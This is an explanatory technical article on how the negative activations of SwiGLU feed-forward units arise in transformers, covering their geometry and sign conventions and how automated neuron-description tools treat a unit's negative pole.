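# Interpreting the negative activations of SwiGLU hidden units

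## How can a SwiGLU hidden unit be strongly negative?

SwiGLU is a design for the feed-forward layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A feed-forward layer contains thousands of hidden units, or neurons, each of which produces one number, its activation, at every position in a text. Researchers usually describe a unit by collecting the texts on which its activation is highest and looking for what they have in common. They developed this method alongside older layer designs, in which only positive activations could be large. A SwiGLU unit can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers understand its negative values much less well.

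### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, its embedding. The model then keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers carry information between positions, while feed-forward layers work on each position separately. Both kinds of layer "read" the stream by computing something from it and "write" to it by adding the result. Because every write is an addition, a layer can remove what an earlier layer wrote only by adding a vector that points the opposite way. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score, a logit, for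 each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the next one.

The original feed-forward layer has two weight matrices with a simple activation function between them. Each hidden unit takes the dot product of the normalised stream x with its input weights, which measures how far x points in one direction, and applies the activation function to get the activation a. The layer then adds a · w_out to the stream, where w_out is the unit's vector of output weights. The direction of w_out is fixed after training, so on any given token a determines only how much of that direction the layer adds, and with which sign.

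The layer's output is the sum of these contributions. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva et al., 2022) treats each contribution as a separate "sub-update". A model with 10 layers of 3,000 units makes 30,000 sub-updates for every token, and only a few have high weights.

### Why older units are never strongly negative

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), the oldest common activation function in these layers, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU unit never has a negative activation.

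Two smoother functions later replaced it in many models. Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the GELU in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016). It multiplies the input by Φ(input), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. The SiLU, also known as Swish, multiplies the input z by the logistic sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both multipliers lie between 0 and 1. They are near 1 for large positive inputs, so the output is almost equal to the input, and near 0 for large negative inputs, so the output is almost zero. A moderately negative input gives a small negative output. As *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) explains, the SiLU is negative for every negative input but approaches zero as the input goes to minus infinity, so it must have a lowest point.

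*Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) puts the SiLU's lowest point at about −0.28, for an input of about −1.28. Setting the derivative, σ(z)(1 + z(1 − σ(z))), to zero gives z = −(1 + e^z), so z ≈ −1.278. At that input, SiLU(z) = z + 1 ≈ −0.278. For more negative inputs the output moves back toward zero, reaching −0.14 at −3 and −0.015 at −6. The GELU has a shallower dip, to about −0.17 near an input of −0.75.

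The activation of a unit that uses SiLU alone can reach 5 or 50 but never falls below −0.278. The unit can therefore add a large multiple of its output vector to the residual stream, but can subtract at most 0.278 times that vector.

### The second factor in SwiGLU

SwiGLU removes this floor by multiplying two numbers. It builds on the gated linear unit (GLU), which *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin et al., 2016) introduced. A GLU computes two linear functions of the same input, passes one through a sigmoid, and multiplies the results. The sigmoid's output is between 0 and 1, so it acts as a gate that determines how much of the other function's value gets through.

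*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) put this construction into the transformer's feed-forward layer and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. Swish gives SwiGLU, GELU gives GEGLU, and ReLU gives ReGLU. All of these layers need three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the hidden units per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and computation equal. After 524,288 training steps, the held-out log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 1.636 for SwiGLU, 1.633 for GEGLU, and 1.677 for the ReLU baseline. Swish without the second factor reached 1.683, slightly worse than ReLU, so the gain came from the multiplication. Even a version that multiplied the two linear functions with no activation function reached 1.648.

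Strongly negative units entered language models as a side effect of a change that Shazeer justified by its test scores. He did not discuss the sign of the products, and his only explanation for the improvement was "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. Google's Gemma models use GEGLU, which behaves almost the same in this respect.

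For a single unit the formula is short. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write it out with three weight vectors per unit. Two of these, w_gate and w_in, act on the normalised stream x:

- gate input: g = w_gate · x
- value: u = w_in · x
- activation: a = SiLU(g) · u

The layer then adds a · w_out to the stream, as before. The value u passes through no activation function, so it can be any number, positive or negative. SiLU(g) also has no upper limit, so the product of the two can be as far below zero as above it.

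The same quantities have several names in papers and code. TransformerLens, in the last column, is a widely used library for inspecting transformers.

| Quantity | Name in most model code | Other names | TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, gate input | gate projection | gate pre-activation | hook_pre |
| u, value | up projection | in, linear input | hook_pre_linear |
| a, activation | input to the down projection | hidden activation, neuron | hook_post |
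| w_out, output weights | down projection | out | – |

The meanings of "up", "activation" and σ vary across models and papers. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* that the up projection comes just before the activation function in GPT-2-style models, a position the gate projection takes in a SwiGLU model. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses "activation" for SiLU(g) alone, which cannot go below −0.278 whatever the unit writes to the residual stream. Some papers use σ for the sigmoid and others use it for the whole SiLU, so a = σ(g) · u can describe either the original GLU or SwiGLU.

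### The four sign combinations

SiLU(g) always has the same sign as g, so the activation a is positive when g and u have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. Each sign of a can therefore come from two combinations of signs, and the size of a differs greatly among the four combinations.

| g | SiLU(g) | u | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.858 | 4 | 11.43 |
| 3 | 2.858 | −4 | −11.43 |
| −1.28 | −0.278 | 4 | −1.11 |
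| −1.28 | −0.278 | −4 | 1.11 |
| −6 | −0.015 | 4 | −0.06 |
| −6 | −0.015 | −4 | 0.06 |

With g = 3 the gate is open, and the activation is close to the product g · u, which would be 12 or −12. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses this approximation for all large activations and derives from it which inputs make a unit strongly positive or strongly negative. In the rows where g = −1.28, the gate is at its minimum, which is negative, so the same values of u give activations a tenth as large with the signs reversed. At g = −6 the gate is nearly closed, and u has little effect on the activation.

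A unit's activation can be negative in two ways. If the gate is open and the value u is negative, the activation has no lower limit. If the gate input is slightly negative and u is positive, the activation's magnitude is at most 0.278u, so reaching −11.43 would require u to be at least about 41.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) documents a unit whose highest listed activation is +2.76, on program code full of comparison and negation operators, and whose lowest is −4.53, on a sentence about something that did not happen "until 1817". A slightly negative gate input could produce −4.53 only if the value were above 16. The unit's gate weights respond strongly to words like "until" in the sentences with the most negative activations, so an open gate is much more likely to be the cause. This unit's strongest responses are negative, so a list of its highest activations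 would omit them.

Large negative activations also occur in ReGLU, whose gate is a plain ReLU and can never be negative. For example, a ReGLU unit with g = 3 and u = −4 has an activation of −12. The large values therefore come from multiplying a positive gate value by a negative u, and the dip in SiLU accounts only for the small negative activations.

A moderately negative activation could have come from either route. The value −1.11 in the table came from g = −1.28 and u = 4, but g = 3 and u = −0.39 would give the same result. The first input points against w_gate and strongly along w_in, while the second points strongly along w_gate and slightly against w_in. A tool that stores only a cannot distinguish them. This ambiguity mostly disappears at the extremes, because a very negative activation with a negative gate input would require an unusually large u. The small route is still worth considering,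 since its limit grows with |u| and some studies of negative gate inputs have found effects on model behaviour.

### What a negative activation does to the output

A unit with a = −11.43 subtracts 11.43 · w_out from the residual stream. The effect on the prediction depends on how w_out aligns with the tokens' unembedding vectors. In the analysis by Geva and colleagues, a sub-update scales each token's probability according to the activation times the dot product of w_out with that token's vector. A positive activation promotes tokens whose dot product with w_out is positive and suppresses those whose dot product is negative. A negative activation does the reverse.

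Suppose the dot product for some token is 0.1. An activation of 11.43 raises the token's logit by 1.14, which multiplies its probability by about 3.1 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. An activation of −11.43 multiplies it by about 0.32. The small route, with a = −1.11, multiplies it by about 0.89, and the nearly shut gate hardly changes it. These figures cover only the direct effect, leaving out the final normalisation and anything that later layers compute from the changed stream.

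Gerstner and Schütze describe a unit in OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, that promotes a token when its activation is negative. It is unit 10,972 in layer 30 (both counted from zero). Its gate opens when the stream does not already point towards the token *when*. If time-related tokens are likely at that point, the value is negative and so is the activation. Since w_out points away from *when*, subtracting it makes *when* more likely. One large negative activation occurs on "at" in "puts you on multiple webpages at". If time-related tokens are unlikely, the activation is positive and the unit makes *when* even less likely. Describing the unit from its positive activations alone would therefore miss that it also promotes *when*. Gerstner and Schütze chose their case studies for being easy to interpret, and all of them come from the last few layers, so the example shows that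 the mechanism exists but not how common it is.

The labels "positive" and "negative" are arbitrary in a gated unit. If one reverses the signs of both w_in and w_out, every positive activation becomes negative and vice versa, but the two reversals cancel in the output, so the unit writes exactly the same vector to the stream on every input. Training normally starts from random weights that are as likely to point one way as the other, so chance decides which of the two equivalent versions a model ends up with. The same reversal would not preserve the output of a ReLU or GELU unit, because reversing its input weights changes which inputs activate it. The sign of a SwiGLU unit's activation a therefore means something only in combination with w_out, and the arithmetic gives no reason to treat the positive pole as the main one.

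### Where the positive-only habit comes from

Looking only at a ReLU unit's large positive activations is reasonable, because every other input gives zero or something close to it. Kong and colleagues describe the neglect of the negative region as a carryover from the ReLU era. The practice continued with GELU, where it still left out little as long as researchers were studying the activation itself. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers on post-GELU activations, since only these feed linearly into the residual stream. For their plots, they often used pre-GELU values, because GELU maps all highly negative inputs to near zero, which creates a huge spike there.

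Automated description began in the same setting. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* accompanied the release of GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a GELU model. It reports that the best explanations account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Describing only that behavior leaves out negative activations, which go no lower than −0.17 in GPT-2 but include strongly negative ones in a SwiGLU model. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a viewer for gated neurons, observes that earlier viewing tools also make the older assumption, often without stating it.

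Some researchers now study other units instead of neurons, mainly the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small additional network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches a single recognisable concept. Feature activations are usually zero or positive, whereas a SwiGLU unit can take both positive and negative values.

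## Are the two poles opposites of each other?

The two poles of a SwiGLU unit have exactly opposite effects on the residual stream, but the inputs that produce them are not opposites. Reversing an input that makes a unit strongly positive closes the gate and leaves the activation near zero. The inputs that make the unit most negative are at a right angle to those that make it most positive.

The effects are opposite because activations of 8 and −8 add 8 · w_out and −8 · w_out to the stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that Gemma 3 models normalise the feed-forward layer's output once more before adding it to the stream. This rescales all units' contributions by an amount that varies between tokens, so the two effects can differ in size, but they still point in opposite directions.

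### Where the poles lie on the input side

When the gate is open, the activation is close to the product g · u. Doubling the input doubles both g and u, so it roughly quadruples the activation. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) describes gated layers as piecewise quadratic functions, whereas ordinary feed-forward layers are piecewise linear.

A long enough input could therefore make the activation arbitrarily large, whether positive or negative. Normalisation prevents this by dividing the stream vector by its root-mean-square size before the feed-forward layer uses it. Every input then has the same length, √d for a vector with d coordinates. Many models then multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, but one can absorb that scale into w_gate and w_in. With the length fixed at some value r, only the direction of x can change the activation.

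Let ŵ_gate and ŵ_in be the two reading vectors, w_gate and w_in, scaled to length 1. Then

g · u = |w_gate| |w_in| (ŵ_gate · x)(ŵ_in · x).

For any two numbers p and q, the product pq equals ¼[(p + q)² − (p − q)²]. Applying this to the two dot products gives

(ŵ_gate · x)(ŵ_in · x) = ¼[((ŵ_gate + ŵ_in) · x)² − ((ŵ_gate − ŵ_in) · x)²].

The sum ŵ_gate + ŵ_in and the difference ŵ_gate − ŵ_in are orthogonal, because their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. An input along the sum has no component along the difference, so the subtracted square is zero and the product is at its maximum. An input along the difference gives the most negative product.

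An input pointing exactly opposite to ŵ_gate + ŵ_in has an activation close to zero, because its g is negative and the approximation SiLU(g) ≈ g fails. The squared formula doesn't capture this because it gives x and −x the same value. An input along ŵ_gate − ŵ_in has a positive g and a negative u, so its gate is open and its activation is strongly negative.

If θ is the angle between the two reading vectors, the sum has squared length 2 + 2 cos θ and the difference has squared length 2 − 2 cos θ. Writing K for |w_gate| |w_in| r², the extremes are

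- largest activation: K(1 + cos θ)/2, for x along ŵ_gate + ŵ_in
- most negative activation: −K(1 − cos θ)/2, for x along ŵ_gate − ŵ_in

Both poles thus need a positive gate input, and they differ in the sign of the value. For example, a unit's gate might open on text about food, while its value is positive for the past tense and negative for the future tense. Its positive pole is then text about food in the past tense, and its negative pole is text about food in the future tense. Text about anything else gives an activation near zero in either tense, so neither pole means "not about food".

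### How the angle sets the two extremes

The table gives some cases with K = 100, so an input exactly along w_gate has g = 10 and one exactly along w_in has u = 10. The activations use the actual SiLU, evaluated at the two pole directions.

| cos θ | g and u at the positive pole | a | g and u at the negative pole | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 and 7.07 | 50.0 | 7.07 and −7.07 | −50.0 |
| 0.7 | 9.22 and 9.22 | 85.0 | 3.87 and −3.87 | −14.7 |
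| −0.7 | 3.87 and 3.87 | 14.7 | 9.22 and −9.22 | −85.0 |

When the reading vectors are orthogonal, the two poles are equally strong. When cos θ is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, most inputs that open the gate also have a positive value. Few directions combine an open gate with a strongly negative value, and the positive extreme is nearly six times the size of the negative one. If the reading vectors point in exactly the same direction, g and u always have the same sign, so the unit is never negative. In all other cases, the two pole directions are at right angles.

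The angle also affects how often each sign occurs. If inputs pointed in all directions equally often, a unit with orthogonal reading vectors would have an open gate and a positive value on a quarter of inputs, and an open gate and a negative value on another quarter. With cos θ = 0.7, the shares would be 37% and 13%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski derive the pole directions from the gradient of the activation, the direction in which a small change to x raises a fastest. When the gate is open, the gradient is about u · w_gate + g · w_in. If g and u have the same size, it points along w_in + w_gate when u is positive and along w_in − w_gate when u is negative. They call these two vectors the unit's positive and negative "effective encoders". The negative effective encoder points away from the inputs at the negative pole, which lie along w_gate − w_in, because moving along the encoder makes a strongly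 negative activation less negative. An input that pointed along w_in − w_gate would usually close the gate.

They attribute the right angle between the effective encoders to the right angle between w_in and w_gate. But the dot product of w_in + w_gate and w_in − w_gate is |w_in|² − |w_gate|², so the effective encoders are orthogonal exactly when w_in and w_gate have equal lengths. If w_in and w_gate were orthogonal but w_in were twice as long, the effective encoders would have a cosine of 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Using unit vectors avoids this problem. It is also the right choice at the poles, where g is proportional to the length of w_gate and u to the length of w_in, so the lengths cancel and the gradient points along ŵ_in + ŵ_gate or ŵ_in − ŵ_gate.

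### What the angle is in trained models

Gerstner and Schütze calculated the cosines between w_gate, w_in and w_out for every unit in 12 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Yi families. They mainly wanted to find out whether units strengthen or weaken the directions they detect, but their analysis also included the cosine between the two reading vectors, w_gate and w_in. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they describe as representative, the absolute value of this cosine is mostly close to zero, though almost every layer has outliers.

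Gerstner and Schütze's counts for OLMo-7B indicate how rare the outliers are. To classify units, they treat a cosine above 0.5 as clearly different from zero. In 159,879 of the model's 352,256 units, the output vector passes this cutoff with at least one reading vector. In only 1,113 of these units, or 0.7%, do the two reading vectors also pass it with each other. Gerstner and Schütze do not give the same breakdown for the remaining units.

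The cutoff for "nearly orthogonal" is loose, since a unit whose reading vectors have a cosine of 0.45 meets it even though its positive extreme could be 2.6 times the size of its negative one. The distribution of cosines centres near zero, which is better evidence that most units could reach both poles about equally.

However, near-orthogonality needs little explanation. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the size of OLMo-7B's residual stream, typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. Training starts from random weights, so the reading vectors begin almost orthogonal. The finding may mean only that training rarely pulls them together.

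### Double checking

Gerstner and Schütze propose that orthogonal reading vectors are useful. In several of their case studies, w_gate and w_in have little geometric similarity but seem to detect the same concept, a pattern they call double checking. This can happen because two orthogonal vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1).

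Having two different reading vectors makes the unit's positive response more precise. If both vectors were (1, 0), the unit would be positive for every input with a positive first coordinate, which is half of the plane. With w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = (0, 1), an activation with an open gate is positive only when both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane.

Unit 4,180 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B is a clear example, with a cosine of −0.03 between its reading vectors. The tokens closest to w_gate include *here* and *therein*, and those closest to w_in include *here* and *in*. Gerstner and Schütze interpret both sets as signs that the model is predicting an expression of place. When both signs are present, the unit promotes *there*. Its strongest positive activation in their sample of 20 million tokens is on "here or", where the next word is "there".

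In the small example, the positive pole points exactly in the direction of the shared concept, (1, 1). The negative pole is (1, −1), where the gate's test succeeds and the value's test gives a clearly opposite result. Double checking therefore gives the negative pole a narrower meaning than "the concept is absent", because the activation is near zero when the concept is absent and neither test responds.

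Another OLMo-7B unit, number 8,607 in layer 25, illustrates the difference. All three of its weight vectors relate to cities, and the unit activates on *Paris*. The opposite of its output vector relates to national governments and to places that are not cities, such as villages. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the unit promotes these alternatives when the gate opens but the value does not indicate a city. "Paris" can, for instance, mean the French government. They based this on a quick look at the weights and did not test it by changing the unit's activation. If they are right, the negative pole represents things that resemble a city in one respect but not in another, which is a much narrower category than everything that is not a city.

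Double checking is a plausible use for orthogonal reading vectors, but the survey does not show that this is why they are common. They would also be common if most units combined two unrelated conditions, as in the food example. We cannot estimate from the case studies how often each happens, because Gerstner and Schütze did not pick them at random.

### How closely real activations follow the geometry

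The derivation allows inputs to point in any direction, but a model processing real text produces a much smaller set of inputs, few of them close to a pole. The activation depends only on the part of x in the plane of the two reading vectors, and grows with the square of that part's length. An input with a cosine of 0.2 to the positive pole direction and no component along the negative one reaches only 4% of the largest possible activation.

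Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at real activations in Gemma 3 4B, a GEGLU model. Unit 4,865 in layer 22 has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails on both sides. Most of its activations have a positive gate input, with positive and negative values about equally common. They also sampled 300 units from layers 15, 20 and 22, kept only activations whose magnitude exceeded a threshold, and averaged the gradient directions for each unit. The averages cluster along w_in + w_gate on the positive side and along w_in − w_gate on the negative side, which they describe as a rough match with the prediction.

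This gives the account of the poles some support, but the test is limited because with an open gate the gradient is always a combination of w_gate and w_in, whatever the text. Only the proportions can vary, and they depend on the relative sizes of g and u. The clustering therefore shows that g and u are about equally large, on average, when a unit is strongly active. If a unit's large activations came from a huge g and a small u, its gradient would have been close to w_in. Because this is an average, a unit that alternated between a dominant g and a dominant u would have the same mean direction as one in which they were always balanced.

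Shabalin and Piotrowski also report that strong activations in the model are about equally often positive and negative. An even split within a single unit would show that the unit favours neither pole, but an even split across many units would appear even if every unit strongly favoured one pole, because training is equally likely to make the favoured pole positive or negative.

The six main case studies by Gerstner and Schütze let us check the formula on individual units. These units are from OLMo-7B, whose normalisation has no learned scale, so the weight cosines need no correction. The table compares the predicted ratio of the two extremes, (1 + cos θ)/(1 − cos θ), with the ratio of the largest activations Gerstner and Schütze found in text.

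| Unit (layer.number) | cos θ | Predicted ratio, positive to negative | Largest positive a | Most negative a | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | 0.53 | 3.2 | 13.75 | −2.25 | 6.1 |
| 28.9766 | 0.48 | 2.8 | 18.63 | −3.66 | 5.1 |
| 29.10900 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 12.79 | −2.18 | 5.9 |
| 29.4180 | −0.03 | 0.95 | 14.41 | −2.31 | 6.2 |
| 30.10972 | −0.45 | 0.38 | 2.67 | −6.14 | 0.43 |
| 31.9634 | −0.72 | 0.17 | 5.12 | −3.48 | 1.5 |

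The formula correctly predicts the stronger pole in four of the five units where it predicts a clear difference. Its prediction is close for 30.10972, the unit that promotes *when*, and about a factor of two too low for the first three. It fails for 31.9634, where the pole that should be much weaker is the stronger one, and for 29.4180, the *there* unit, whose two poles should be almost equal but are not. Text often contains places where *there* is likely, which raises both g and u, but it may rarely contain anything that opens this unit's gate while making the value strongly negative. Six units from the last few layers cannot show how common such failures are, but they do show that the angle does not determine how a unit behaves on text.

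One reason is that real inputs do not point in all directions equally often. If they did, every unit's gate would be open half the time. The dataset behind Gerstner and Schütze's GLUScope viewer records how often each OLMo-7B unit had a positive gate input. This frequency has a strong negative correlation with the cosine between w_in and w_out, so gates differ systematically in how often they open.

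Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, traces part of this unevenness to the average of the residual stream over a large body of text, a component that all inputs share. In the middle layers of Phi-2, which has ungated GELU layers, this component keeps more than 99.9% of units inactive by default, and its influence is about 50 times that of the units' own bias terms. When Tuomi removed it from the stream, units exceeded the activity threshold about nine times as often. Tuomi also scanned eight models and found the same mechanism in every family that uses GELU or SiLU.

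In a SwiGLU unit, a shared component of this kind could affect the value as well as the gate. If w_in overlaps with it, u has a positive or negative baseline instead of zero, which makes one pole easier to reach than the other even when the reading vectors are exactly orthogonal. Tuomi measured the gate side, so the size of this effect is still unknown.

### Which pole is the negative one

Reversing both w_in and w_out leaves a unit's output unchanged, so the sign of its activation is a convention. The reversal swaps the pole directions ŵ_gate + ŵ_in and ŵ_gate − ŵ_in, and changes the sign of cos θ. In the worked table, this turns the first case with cos θ = 0.7 into the case with cos θ = −0.7. The two extremes are the same, but their names are exchanged.

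The link between each pole and its effect does not depend on which pole is called positive. After the reversal, inputs that were at the positive pole have a negative activation, but the unit still adds the same vector for them.

The sign of w_gate determines which inputs open the gate, so reversing it changes the unit even if w_in or w_out is reversed too. Reversing w_gate and w_in together preserves the product g · u, but SiLU then suppresses the inputs it used to let through. Reversing w_gate and w_out together doesn't preserve the unit's output either, because SiLU(−g) is not equal to −SiLU(g).

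The size of an activation is partly conventional too. Multiplying w_in by 3 and dividing w_out by 3 triples every activation without changing what the unit writes. An activation of −6 in one unit therefore does not necessarily contribute more than −2 in another, and a fair comparison has to account for the length of w_out. This rescaling does not change the ratio between the poles within one unit.

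The convention matters when researchers label units by their output vectors. Earlier work on GPT-2 distinguished prediction units, whose output vector strongly promotes a small set of tokens, from suppression units, whose output vector strongly suppresses one. The output vector alone is not enough to tell them apart in a gated unit, because a negative activation reverses its effect. Gerstner and Schütze therefore multiply the measure of whether w_out promotes or suppresses tokens by the cosine between w_in and w_gate, their guess at the activation's usual sign. Both factors change sign when the convention is reversed, so their product stays the same. They count 1,319 prediction units and 410 suppression units in OLMo-7B this way, but they consider the guess "not very trustworthy", and the behaviour of 31.9634 supports their caution.

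That unit also appears in their publications with both signs. In the 2025 paper, its output vector points away from *again*, and its activation is positive in contexts where the next word is *meanwhile* or *instead*. In Gerstner and Schütze's later paper on GLUScope, its output vector points towards *again*, and its activation is negative in the same kind of context. The unit makes *again* less likely in such contexts in both versions.

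## How do neuron-description tools handle negative examples?

Most tools that describe neurons in words use only a unit's highest activations, so they leave out the negative pole. The largest collection of descriptions for a SwiGLU model has a separate description for each pole. However, each description's score is based almost entirely on examples from its own pole, so a high-scoring description might fit the opposite pole just as well.

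### The method for GPT-2

Later tools follow the method OpenAI published for GPT-2 in 2023. For each neuron, a program collects the text excerpts that contain the neuron's highest activations. GPT-4 receives some of these excerpts and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. In a separate prompt, usually called simulation, GPT-4 receives the explanation and some excerpts without their activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

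*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) explains how the activations enter these prompts. OpenAI rescaled them to a scale of 0 to 10 and gave the explaining model a list of tokens, each with its rescaled activation. The simulating model assigned a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation was the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. If 8 and 10 each had a probability of 0.5, the predicted activation was 9.

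This scale has no negative numbers, which matters little for GPT-2. In a SwiGLU unit whose activations range from −12 to 12, the same method would miss half of the extreme values. The first step would never select the excerpts near −12. If one appeared anyway among the random excerpts that OpenAI also used for scoring, the lowest value the simulator could predict would be 0, the same value it predicts for a token that leaves the unit inactive.

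The average explanation score for GPT-2 was only 0.151. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers, first noticed that the explanations were too broad. This is a bigger problem in a SwiGLU unit, because a broad explanation can cover both positive and negative activations even though they have opposite effects on the residual stream.

### A separate description for each pole

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published a method for describing all 458,752 hidden units of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 SwiGLU layers with 14,336 units each. Since the activations in this model can be positive or negative, they describe the two cases separately for each unit.

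Their excerpts come from a dataset of a million chatbot conversations and a 10-billion-token sample of web text. Each excerpt is up to 95 tokens long, including a standard 30-token opening that Llama uses for chats. They divide the text into three equal parts, for writing, selecting and testing the descriptions. Within each part, they collect two sets of exemplars for every unit, one with its most positive activations and one with its most negative.

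The explainer, a language model, receives 10 to 20 exemplars from one of these sets. Choi and colleagues found that lists of tokens and numbers led to worse descriptions, so they present the excerpts as ordinary text with braces around the most strongly activating tokens. The braces do not show an activation's size or sign, so the explainer could not distinguish positive from negative examples in a mixed set.

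For each pole, the explainer writes many candidate descriptions from different selections of exemplars. Their quality varies widely, and five candidates for the positive pole of a unit in layer 31 scored from 0.01 to 0.86. The best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the worst mentioned technical information and official documentation.

Choosing among so many candidates requires a fast simulator. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to take a description and an excerpt and output a whole number from 0 to 10 for every token. They first trained it on exemplars from 2,109 units, with separate sets for the two poles, paired with randomly chosen candidates. They then used this simulator to pick the best candidates for another 2,000 units, and used the results to train the final simulator.

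The simulator scores each candidate on 25 excerpts from the part of the text reserved for selection. Twenty are the most extreme excerpts for the pole in question, and five are random. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations over all tokens in the 25 excerpts.

The last step is distillation, which means training one model on the best outputs of another. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate descriptions for each pole of 2,000 units, then fine-tuned it on the best ones. With 50 candidates, the fine-tuned explainer scored as high as the original would have with about 150. They then used it to write 25 candidates for every pole in the model and kept the highest-scoring one for each.

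The explainer cost $15,951 and the simulations cost $5,174, together about 4.6 cents per unit. Each unit has two descriptions, so each description cost about 2.3 cents. Describing the second pole is therefore inexpensive compared with using an expert, who took about 3.6 minutes per unit to describe one pole.

The expert, a co-author whose descriptions had consistently scored higher than those of three other people, described one randomly chosen pole of each of 100 randomly chosen units. On the test excerpts, the automated descriptions had a mean score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the expert's, and scored higher for 75 of the 100 units. The expert could revise each description after seeing its score, but wrote an average of three per unit, while the automated method could choose from 25 candidates.

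The scores depend heavily on the simulator. When Choi and colleagues used a larger Llama model that they had not fine-tuned, the two means fell to 0.38 and 0.34. They warn that fine-tuning can teach a simulator links between descriptions and activations that people would not recognise. A person who read the description might therefore not predict the unit's activations as well as a score of 0.61 suggests.

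### How a negative activation becomes a number from 0 to 10

The simulator uses a scale from 0 to 10 for both poles, so large negative activations must become positive at some point. Choi and colleagues write that they normalise and discretise the real activations to this range, but do not explain how they handle the sign.

A tool must flip the sign of the activations before scoring a description of a negative pole, or correct descriptions will score badly. Suppose a unit has an activation of −12 on certain words and about 0 everywhere else. A correct description leads the simulator to predict 10 on those words and 0 on the others. Without the sign change, the predictions would be highest where the activations were lowest, so the correlation would be close to −1 and the selection step would reject the description. Multiplying the activations by a positive number or adding a constant would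 not help, because neither changes the correlation.

There are three simple ways to make the negative pole positive:

- Reverse all signs, so that activations from the opposite pole become negative.
- Reverse all signs, then replace the values below zero with 0.
- Drop the minus signs, so that both poles count as positive.

The simulator's training data cannot use the first rule, because its range stops at 0. Scoring could use any of the three rules, and they all give the same result if an excerpt contains no large activations from the opposite pole. Choi and colleagues show a few excerpts that mix the poles, such as a passage about beers from both coasts among the exemplars for a unit whose poles respond to the East and West Coast. The choice of rule affects the score on such passages, and it would matter much more if researchers tested each description on exemplars from both poles.

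### Why a vague description can score well

The invented unit from the previous section activates positively on text about food in the past tense and negatively on text about food in the future tense. Its positive exemplars might include "we ate the soup" and "she baked two loaves", and its negative exemplars "we will eat the soup" and "she is going to bake two loaves".

If a tool pools both sets of exemplars, or ranks excerpts by the absolute value of the activation, the explainer receives food sentences in both tenses. A sensible description of this mixture is "words about food", which is true of every exemplar but leaves out the tense. Tense determines whether the unit adds or subtracts its output vector, so this description alone is not enough to predict the unit's effect.

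Pooling positive and negative examples tends to produce a description of whatever opens the gate, since the two usually have that in common. In this example, the gate responds to something easy to name. For other units, the explainer might find no common theme and give a vague description like "various words in informal text".

Separate exemplar sets avoid mixing positive and negative examples, but they don't guarantee a specific description. Given only the positive exemplars, the explainer might write "food in the past tense" or still write "words about food". Both descriptions fit all the exemplars it received, so the selection step has to choose between them.

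Suppose each of the 20 most extreme excerpts for the positive pole has one token at full strength and zeros elsewhere, and the five random excerpts have only zeros and do not mention food. Suppose also that the simulator applies the descriptions "food in the past tense" and "words about food" perfectly. It marks the same 20 tokens with either description, so both get a score of 1. The results differ only when we add the 20 most extreme excerpts for the negative pole. The simulator then still marks 20 tokens with "food in the past tense", but it marks 40 with "words about food". The table shows the scores under the three rules for excerpts of 95 tokens.

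| Description of the positive pole | Own pole and random excerpts only | Both poles, opposite values negative | Both poles, opposite values set to 0 | Both poles, signs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "food in the past tense" | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| "words about food" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

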